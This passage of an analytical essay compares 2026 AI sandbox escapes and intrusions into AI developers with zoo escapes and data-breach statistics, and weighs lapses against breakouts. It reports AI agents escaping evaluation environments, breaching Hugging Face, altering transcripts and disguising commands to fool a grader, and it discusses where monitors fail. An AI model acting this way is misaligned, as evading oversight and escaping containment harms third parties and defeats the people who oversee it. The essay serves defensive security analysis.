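The last row has the narrowest interval only because nine results of one problem are counted as separate evidence. The fourth row is easier to defend. Irregular's claim that a single scenario was responsible is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. They may be describing different things, since Irregular's post is mostly about the fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and Anthropic's is about the open internet connection. There were several mistakes if each developer had its own misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, but only one if Irregular built a single faulty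 environment and sold it to all of them.

The claim people usually take from zoos is also narrower than "procedural". It is that somebody left something open, and only two of the four clusters, Irregular's and Kimi K3's, fit that description. The interval for the share of lapses alone runs from 19% to 81%, which is too wide to be very informative.

These intervals assume that the known clusters are a fair sample of all the failures, which they probably aren't. Four clusters became public within about three weeks, largely because one disclosure prompted other people to look. Searches for internet access are good at finding models that used an open connection, but may be worse at finding a model that hides what it did. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their transcripts and found a way to make one command look like another. Investigators saw no sign that the agents had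 changed the master copy, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated grader. But if a later model did change the master copy, investigators could mistake its actions for human error, as the Omaha zoo staff did when they found an open door and blamed the keepers.

### What reporting would settle the share

Estimating the share to within ten percentage points would take up to 96 independent cases, as it would for zoos. At four clusters a year, collecting 96 would take 24 years, and the models would be very different by then. Like zoos, developers could learn more by also reporting lapses and attempts that didn't lead to an escape.

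To estimate how often lapses occur, developers would need to publish how many separate configurations they used and how many had a fault. Suppose a developer tested the internet connection of 500 independently prepared environments and found five that were online by mistake. The same method as before would put the rate of such lapses between about 0.5% and 2.1%, a far more precise estimate than the public incidents can provide. To estimate how often breakouts succeed, developers would need to report how many times a model attacked a barrier they had confirmed was closed, and how many times it got through. Together with the number of times models used an open route, these figures would allow separate estimates of how often people leave a route open by mistake, how often models use one, and how often models get through a working barrier.

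Each incident report would also need to name the shared cause, so that readers could tell whether the four companies had separate problems or the same one. It should give the date of the barrier's last test and list the earlier warnings and the teams that received them. OpenAI's case might not be the plain breakout it appears to be when the May and June events are left out.

METR has proposed something similar for the models involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones so that the basic facts could be published sooner.

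So far, independent investigators have said little about why the barriers failed. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research limited their inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between July 7 and July 13. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the message boards that agents had used since May. The public account of the proxy, the alert and the restart therefore comes from OpenAI, which says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. An inquiry into what share of the failures were lapses would have to start with the topics this one excluded.

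## Access controls on advanced AI: credentials, contractors and insiders

People also try to get into AI developers' systems, whether to use a restricted model, copy its weights or read internal files. A sandbox doesn't stop them. In the few publicly known cases, access usually came through a contractor, a supplier or someone the developer already trusted. Studies of data breaches at other organisations show intruders making more use of software flaws, but mostly flaws that were already known.

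### A guessed address and shared accounts

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg published the story on April 21, so the access had lasted about two weeks by then.

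An unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. One person involved worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used accounts and keys that authorised contractors shared, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026). The group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones, and Tom's Hardware adds that knowledge from a data breach helped. None of this required a software flaw. The main cause was a lapse, since shared accounts let in people nobody had approved.

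Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The wording suggests that the company learned of the access from journalists, although its own staff may have noticed something earlier. It found no evidence that the access affected its core systems. The group reportedly avoided hacking and asked the model for simple things such as websites, which would have made the access harder to spot because ordinary requests from a contractor's account look like normal work.

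Each person with a valid credential is a little like a door that keepers use every day. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of leaking or misusing their credential in a given year. With 20 people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 200, it is about 87%. Sharing an account doesn't change these figures, but it makes a leak harder to trace because the log shows the same name for every user.

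### Two tests that went through other companies' software

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. The agents got in through commercial software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

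The 12 hours don't include some earlier failures. Anthropic says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to the suppliers' tools only when that failed, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. The systems held business contacts and basic account records for some customers. The agents did not reach customers' conversations, the source code of Anthropic's AI systems or model weights.

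Cathedral concluded that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Cathedral benefits from an alarming result because it sells security tools to the US government and to companies. Anthropic has the opposite incentive. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought the researchers had found a major problem, and that Anthropic could have handled it better even though it is hard for every company.

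Neither side has named the flaws, so the cause is uncertain. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, which suggests that it had not simply neglected to install an existing one. But Anthropic had chosen which tools to connect to salary records and Slack, and an employee who resigned in September had publicly criticised the company's reliance on ordinary commercial software. So Anthropic may have misjudged how strong this barrier was, even if it had installed every available update.

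Three months earlier, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI got into OpenAI by a similar route. With help from Anthropic's Claude, they combined two critical flaws to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). They started from OpenAI's public help forum, and the accounts gave them access to the company's private code. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they submitted a proposed change to the code. The whole process took less than 72 hours, and OpenAI responded promptly and paid them a reward, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

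One of the flaws was in an image-processing component of the forum software, Discourse. A fix existed, but it had not reached the version of the Debian operating system on which Discourse built its package. The delay was not obviously OpenAI's fault, since OpenAI would have had to inspect the components of another organisation's product to discover the problem.

AI made both intrusions faster, but the intruders used it to find a poorly protected indirect route. When Cathedral attacked Anthropic's own software directly, it failed. If other attackers behave the same way, better tools may at first lead to more intrusions through suppliers, while the developer's strongest barriers remain intact.

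### People already inside

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that somebody had installed it about two days earlier (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device*, 2026). Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer who, they say, had no authority to enter the room. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgment (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026).

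If the allegation is true, the engineer was already past the barriers that keep strangers out of the building. The room had no security camera at the time. Neither a better password policy nor faster software updates would have made a difference.

The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023. That February, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files for download on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not recall the copies that spread from there. Meta had already sent the files to people outside the company, relying on their agreement not to pass them on, so the leak did not require a break-in.

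### Sorting the cases

Outside release, one of the four causes, fully fits only the LLaMA leak, because nobody took a model in the other cases. In those cases, we can still ask whether people left the barrier open, misjudged it, or kept it in good condition until an intruder broke through.

| Case | Duration | Who noticed | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Permanent | The public, once the files were online | Outside release past a mismeasured barrier: a promise |
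| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | At least two weeks | A source who told Bloomberg | Lapse: shared accounts and keys |
| OpenAI employees' accounts, July 2026 | Under 72 hours to get in | The researchers, who reported it | Lapse by a supplier: a fix not passed on |
| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | Under 12 hours to get in, then closed the same day | Anthropic's monitoring, at least in part | Uncertain: unnamed flaws in suppliers' software |
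| Recording device at OpenAI, September 2026 | About two days | OpenAI staff | Alleged insider; unclear how the room was secured |

The Mythos group is the clearest example of outsiders getting in through an opening that somebody had left, although a contractor's employee helped them. Hacktron's researchers are another example, if a missing fix counts as an opening. Cathedral's entry could count as forced if the flaws were unknown and Anthropic had good reason to trust the software.

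These cases support the view that most failures are lapses, but there are only five of them, and two are public because the intruders were researchers who reported themselves, which a foreign intelligence service would not do.

### How intruders get into other organisations

Studies of data breaches have far larger samples. The best known is the annual Data Breach Investigations Report from the American telecoms company Verizon. Its 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

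| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Breaches that began with stolen credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Breaches involving a third party | 30% | 48% |
| Breaches to which people contributed, by mistake or by being deceived | 60% | 62% |
| Confirmed breaches in the sample | 12,195 | Over 22,000 |

The first two rows show how intruders initially got in. The next two overlap with them and with each other. If a supplier's employee is tricked into giving away a password, and an intruder uses it to reach the supplier's customer, the breach belongs in three of the four rows. Comparing the 62% with the 31% therefore doesn't show whether people or software are the bigger problem. The 62% also includes both people who sent a file to the wrong address and people who fell for a skilled deception.

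Verizon (2026) reports that software flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Software flaws' share more than doubled in two years, from 14% in the 2024 edition.

With a sample this large, chance could account for less than one percentage point of the latest rise. A change in the kinds of cases that reach Verizon could account for much more. Verizon combines data from many contributors, and the number of breaches nearly doubled in a year. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 2,400 breaches through flaws in the earlier edition and 6,800 in the later one. Breaches through stolen credentials went from about 2,700 to 2,900, so their share fell by two-fifths even though their number rose slightly. If one new contributor supplied many cases involving flaws, the shares could have shifted this way without any change in how attackers behave.

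Figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, are another reason for caution about concluding that software flaws account for a growing share of intrusions. In each year from 2021 to 2024, Mandiant traced between 32% and 38% of intrusions with a known starting point to software flaws, with no steady rise. Mandiant's clients differ from Verizon's sample, so the two shares needn't match.

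### Slow repairs and fast attackers

Most of the breaches in Verizon's 31% were probably lapses, not cases of an intruder defeating an intact barrier. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the flaws as known, and failing to install an available fix is a lapse. A rise in the use of flaws can therefore reflect more lapses, even though it sounds like a rise in technical skill.

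The researchers attribute the increase more to organisations falling behind with repairs than to attackers using AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. OffSeq's *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that the median time to install a fix rose from 32 days to 43, and that organisations had fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Organisations may have fallen behind without becoming more careless, because a team that works as fast as last year will fall behind if it has more flaws to fix. Tenable, a security company that supplied some of the data, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* a large increase in the number of flaws on the US government's list of urgent repairs.

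Verizon's press release gives AI more prominence, saying it is "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry". Verizon sells security services, so it has a commercial reason to stress a new threat. But it also explains how AI helps attackers, who can in some cases use it to start exploiting a newly published flaw within hours instead of months, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR*.

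Slow repairs matter more when attackers are fast, just as an unlatched gate matters more when the animal tries it every night. Suppose a company takes 43 days to install a fix. If attackers need 40 days to turn the published flaw into a working attack, the company is exposed for 3 days. If they need only one day, it is exposed for 42 days, 14 times as long, even though its staff work at the same speed. After a breach, an investigator would find the same missing update in both cases. Going back to 32 days would remove the exposure to the slow attackers but reduce the exposure to the fast ones by only about a quarter.

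In the earlier model of lapses plus breakouts, faster attackers would therefore raise *L* before they raised *B*. But "lapse" becomes a less fair label as attackers speed up. A company that leaves a known flaw open for six weeks has been negligent, or at least understaffed, but even a careful company could lose its data three hours after a flaw became public. A study that classifies breaches only by whether the flaw was known would count both as lapses.

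Verizon's figures can't yet show whether the strongest AI models change the mix, because the data end in October 2025, about five months before Mythos Preview was announced. Attackers were already using weaker models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, as Chowdhary notes. Even if all 30 attacks had succeeded and entered Verizon's sample, they would have made up about 0.1% of it. If Verizon keeps to the same calendar, its next report will be the first to cover attacks made with models of Mythos's class.

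### Breaches that go unnoticed

A breach study can include only breaches that somebody noticed, so it would have missed the Claude intrusions that two victims learned of only from Anthropic.

Some routes are also easier to notice than others. An attack on a flaw may crash a program or leave strange files behind, whereas a login with a stolen password looks like an ordinary employee login. Suppose victims notice half of the intrusions that begin with flaws, but only a fifth of those that begin with stolen credentials. For every 100 breaches in Verizon's sample, the 31 that began with flaws would then represent 62 intrusions and the 13 that began with credentials would represent 65, so stolen credentials would still be the more common way in. The order of the two leading causes depends on the real detection rates, which nobody knows.

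The intruder's purpose can also affect whether the victim learns of a breach. OffSeq reports that 48% of the breaches involved ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware gangs have to tell their victims about the attack to get paid, but a spy who copied a model's weights would want to keep the developer from ever finding out.

Most organisations in the sample are also unlike an AI developer. They attract criminals who want money and will usually move on to an easier target. A government that wants a particular model can't get it from an easier target, and it can spend months trying to compromise a supplier or recruit an employee. AI developers may install updates faster than the average company, which would make intruders rely more on suppliers and insiders. The five cases fit that guess, since each involved a supplier's software, a contractor, an outside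 researcher or an employee. But public cases at two or three well-known companies aren't a representative sample either. The breach studies are better evidence of how intruders usually get into ordinary organisations than of how someone would steal an advanced model.

### What would settle the question

Verizon could answer much of the question about AI by dividing its breaches through software flaws into three groups: those where no fix existed, those where a fix had been out for less than a week, and those where it had been out for longer. The first two groups should grow in the data from 2026 onward if more capable attackers are changing the mix, while the third should grow if organisations are neglecting to apply fixes. About 200 such breaches from each edition would usually be enough to detect a rise in one group from 10% to 20%, and the latest edition has about 6,800.

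AI developers have too few known breaches for that approach, but they can run tests. A developer could ask the same team to reach a marked file using one AI model after another, and record every route the team tried, including those that failed. Cathedral's test was an accidental version of this, because a direct attack failed and one through suppliers succeeded. Repeating the test with each new model would show when direct attacks begin to work.

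Developers could also estimate how many intrusions they miss. Suppose testers logged in with 50 credentials that the developer had agreed to treat as stolen, without warning the security team, and the team noticed 20. The detection rate would be about 40%, with a 90% interval from 29% to 52%. If the same team had caught four real intruders that year, the best estimate of the total number of intruders would be ten. A professional spy would probably hide better than the testers, so the true number could well be higher.

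## Which failures do the most harm and where effort should go

Even if lapses cause most failures, security teams might be right to work on breakouts first, because one rare failure can do more harm than many common ones. That depends on how much harm each kind of failure does and how much of that harm a given amount of work would prevent.

### Frequency and harm

Suppose an organisation has five lapses a year that each do 1 unit of harm, and one breakout every five years (0.2 a year) that does 100 units. Its expected harm each year is

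5 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 5 + 20 = 25

Breakouts are then about 4% of the incidents but cause 80% of the harm. Similarly, the largest 7% of escapes from Norwegian fish farms accounted for 70% of the escaped fish.

The weak point in the example is the assumption that a breakout does 100 times as much harm as a lapse. Harm depends mostly on what the animal or AI does once it is out, and a tiger that walks through an unlocked door is as dangerous as one that clears a wall. In 2026, the breakout at OpenAI did more damage than any of the known lapses. According to OpenAI, its agents ran code in 41 places in Hugging Face's production systems, gained the equivalent of an administrator's control over one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The lapses at Irregular exposed several hundred rows of one company's data and led 15 systems to install a malicious package. Nobody has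 estimated the cost of either, but a ratio of 100 to 1 would be hard to defend.

Some of the difference may also come from how many agents were working together, rather than from how they got out. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents shared what they found, while each run that Anthropic investigated involved one copy of Claude working alone. A similar group might have done just as much damage without breaking out if someone had accidentally left a connection open.

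Breakouts are still likely to do more harm than lapses on average, for two reasons. An occupant that can defeat an intact barrier can probably defeat other people's barriers too. Breakouts also take longer to fix. Operators can close an open connection the day they notice it, but they have to find an unknown flaw before anyone can repair it.

### What a month of work prevents

A team deciding what to do next needs to know how much harm its work would prevent, which breakouts' 80% share of the harm doesn't show. Suppose a month of work could either halve the number of lapses or cut breakouts by a tenth. Halving lapses would prevent 2.5 units of harm a year, and cutting breakouts would prevent 2. The team should start with lapses, even though they cause only a fifth of the harm, because they are much easier to prevent.

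The margin is narrow, however. Breakouts would take priority if a month's work could cut them by more than 12.5%, or if each one did more than 125 units of harm. If their number doubled every six months, as in the earlier illustration, they would take priority after about two months.

| What changes in the example | Prevented by a month on lapses | Prevented by a month on breakouts | Better choice |
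|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 2 | Lapses |
| A breakout does 200 units of harm | 2.5 | 4 | Breakouts |
| A month's work cuts breakouts by a quarter | 2.5 | 5 | Breakouts |
| The team has already halved its lapses | 1.25 | 2 | Breakouts |
| One lapse in 25 does as much harm as a breakout | 12.4 | 2 | Lapses |

The fourth row matters to any team that has more than a month. If each further month has the same proportional effect, a team with seven months would prevent the most harm, 11.9 units a year, by spending two on lapses and five on breakouts. Spending all seven on breakouts would prevent 10.4 units, and spending them all on lapses would prevent just under 5. A team can therefore be right to spend its first month on lapses and still give most of its time to breakouts.

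The last row matters most to people who worry about an irreversible disaster, such as a model copying its weights to computers that nobody can trace. If such a disaster did 10,000 units of harm and only breakouts could cause it, reducing breakouts by even 0.2% would be worth more than halving the lapses. But lapses are 25 times as common as breakouts in this example, so if one lapse in 25 let out a model that did the same thing, lapses would cause as many disasters as breakouts.

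The team could also work on limiting the harm after an escape, which helps whatever the cause. A month's work that cut the harm from every incident by 15% would prevent 3.75 units a year, more than either of the original choices. This option is especially attractive when nobody knows what share of escapes are breakouts, because its value doesn't depend on that share.

### Second keepers, safety entrances and drills

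Zoos try both to prevent lapses and to limit the harm they cause. In April 2019, a keeper at Topeka Zoo in Kansas entered a tiger's outdoor habitat without first locking the tiger indoors, and it attacked her. She had worked at the zoo since 2001 and regularly looked after its tigers, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. No animal escaped, but this was the same kind of lapse as leaving a door unlocked.

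According to Claims Journal, the zoo soon extended a rule it already had for elephants and apes to all carnivores. The rule required one employee to check the locks, the doors and the animals' whereabouts before another entered a space a dangerous animal could reach. The zoo also planned safety entrances for its large carnivores' outdoor habitats. These usually have two gates with a small space between them, so an animal can't get through to the keeper's side if only one gate is open. The zoo was also considering putting two locks on each dangerous door and never giving one person both keys.

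Some of these measures depend more on memory than others. A hurried keeper can skip the second-person check, just as the keeper in Topeka left out the existing step of locking the tiger in. A safety entrance has two gates, so a keeper who forgets one still has the other. Two locks would stop anyone from going in alone, but they could also delay a rescue. In Topeka, three keepers lured the tiger away with meat after a volunteer guide raised the alarm, and the zoo thought the quick response had probably saved their colleague's life.

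It is hard to tell how well the new measures work. The zoo reported that its older procedures had prevented attacks for decades, but attacks are so rare that a long period without one proves little. If a zoo averages one attack every 30 years, it has a 72% chance of going ten years without one even if a new rule has no effect.

Escape drills prepare staff to limit the harm after an animal gets out. British inspectors ask whether a zoo carries out four drills a year, records them and reviews them regularly. At least two should simulate the escape of an animal in the most dangerous category, if the zoo has one. *Up to Standard?* cites Tyson's earlier analysis, in which zoos failed this question in 36.1% of inspection reports from 2014 to 2019. In the paper's own sample of 324 reports from 2012 to 2023, zoos failed it in 134 (41%), more often than any other question. Inspectors also found the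 measures for preventing escapes unsatisfactory in 64 of these reports (20%).

The rise from 36% to 41% doesn't show that zoos got worse, because Tyson counted only a "no" as a failure, while the newer analysis also counted a "yes" if the inspector had attached a condition. A zoo can fail even if it holds drills, for example by holding three a year or by holding four without recording them. The question was new after 2012, and some zoos may not have known about it.

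Chris Lewis and Frankie Osuch, who wrote the newer analysis, work for the campaigning charity Born Free, but government-appointed inspectors gave the scores, so the charity's views are unlikely to explain the high failure rate. A bigger limitation is that the scores measure compliance and don't show whether zoos that hold drills recapture animals faster or have fewer injuries. Zoos could find out by recording how long staff take to respond in each drill and real escape, and pooling the results.

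### What AI testers changed after the 2026 incidents

AI testers adopted measures much like the zoos', but they can test a barrier far more often than a zoo can. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment has no outside connection except to the model being tested. This check is aimed at lapses and takes little effort, and Anthropic thinks it might have prevented the company's own incidents.

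A connection test won't find an unknown flaw, so Anthropic also asks testers to have each model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, without internet access, under close human supervision, and ideally inside a second sandbox. If it gets out, it must stop and report how. Testers can then judge the barrier against the new model's abilities instead of relying on how well it contained the previous model. This addresses mismeasured barriers and may catch some breakouts in advance.

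However, a short trial can miss a rare escape, just as a small sample of transcripts can. If a model escapes once in 1,000 attempts, 100 trial attempts have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, so Anthropic recommends testing at length before an evaluation with many runs. The trial can also be dangerous. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises using AI to attack containment only where actions outside the agreed limits couldn't harm critical systems.

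The UK institute, AISI, used to allow internet access by default in this kind of test, but now requires staff to justify it each time. That should prevent some mismeasured barriers, and it also limits breakouts by leaving fewer connections to exploit. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and could resume most evaluations once it had made this and its other promised changes. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. If so, staff may need to recheck a justification that was sound for one model when they test the next.

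Both organisations also check that a task has a permitted solution, which should reduce both breakouts and the use of open routes.

#### Watching runs and stopping them

In the AISI incident, people took about three days to notice the problem but only about an hour to stop it. If the 19 unsanctioned actions had been evenly spread over those three days, one would have occurred about every four hours. A monitor that ended each run at its first unsanctioned action could therefore have prevented many of them, while a faster shutdown after the alert would have made little difference. AISI has since begun monitoring evaluations as they happen.

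Anthropic's new live monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its own incidents. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. These are the most encouraging results for any of the measures, because the monitors could limit breakouts as well as lapses. But both companies judged their monitors on incidents they already understood, so the results don't show how many new kinds of misbehaviour a monitor would miss.

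An alert is only useful if somebody acts on it, and in June OpenAI's responders let the evaluation continue. Under the company's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who has the authority to pause a run or approve a restart, and is developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

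The rule makes stopping the default when responders are unsure. It might not have helped in June, because the responders knew which evaluation had caused the alert and may have felt sure. The rule will work best if "false alarm" means the model stayed within its limits. If it only means somebody knows which evaluation caused the alert, the same mistake could happen again.

The American agencies recommend drills for AI incidents, ways to stop agents quickly, and stronger containment before work resumes. They also want developers to set criteria for recognising near misses, which could supply some of the missing records. Their ten practices are voluntary. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, similarly advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in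 safeguards.

That warning applies to a result from OpenAI. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products reduced models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. This effect is far larger than halving lapses, and it could limit harm even when a route is open. But it depends on the model continuing to follow instructions, and developers need containment partly in case the model stops.

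| Measure | Cause it mainly addresses | Does it also limit breakouts? | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person check | Lapses | No | No comparison with and without it |
| Safety entrance | Lapses | Somewhat, by adding a gate | No comparison with and without it |
| Escape drill | Any, after the escape | It limits their harm | Records of compliance only |
| Testing that the environment is closed | Lapses | Rarely | A developer's judgement about past incidents |
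| Justifying internet access | Mismeasured barriers | Yes, by removing routes | No published results |
| Having each new model test its sandbox | Mismeasured barriers | Yes, if it finds the flaw first | No published results |
| Live monitoring | Any | Yes | Good results on known incidents |
| Pausing unless the alert is false | Any, after an alert | It limits their harm | No published results |

### Burden and false comfort

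Critics can object that this kind of procedure takes time away from more useful work and makes people feel safer than they are. Both problems occurred at Anthropic. In the spring, before it found its incidents, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Anthropic concedes that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, where the incidents happened. It also found that human reviewers had mistaken some warnings about flawed training environments for false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long.

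British zoo inspections have similar weaknesses. One inspector noted that getting access to the zoo's records had taken too much of the day. According to *Up to Standard?*, inspectors also treated similar faults differently. One zoo had a reptile exhibit without a padlock but received no condition because it fixed the problem during the visit. Another received an immediate condition to lock the gates of a paddock. A zoo may therefore have a clean report because its inspector was more lenient.

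False alarms can make both problems worse. Suppose one test run in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, and a monitor catches 95% of those runs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, it would correctly flag nine or ten and wrongly flag about 1,000. Reviewers who found that 99 alerts in 100 were false would soon be tempted to dismiss them all. If each false alarm paused a run for half an hour, the pauses would total about 500 hours. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the pauses to about 50 hours, and about one alert in 12 would be real.

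The burden is a good reason to include the time each procedure takes in the calculation. In the original example, if halving the lapses took two months instead of one, it would prevent only 1.25 units of harm per month of work, and work on breakouts would come first. Some procedures take very little time, so the burden isn't a reason to drop procedures in general. If checking an environment's internet connection took one minute, a tester could check 500 environments in a little over eight hours.

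False comfort is a stronger objection, because a team can't see it in its own records. A developer could address it by adapting the earlier test with planted credentials. It could secretly misconfigure 40 test environments, connecting them only to a harmless imitation of the internet, and count how many its staff found before the tests began. If they found 38, the best estimate would be that they miss about 5% of such faults, with a 90% interval from roughly 2% to 15%. OpenAI plans similar automated probes to test regularly whether its controls work. A zoo could leave the gate of an empty enclosure unlocked and see whether the second keeper reports it.
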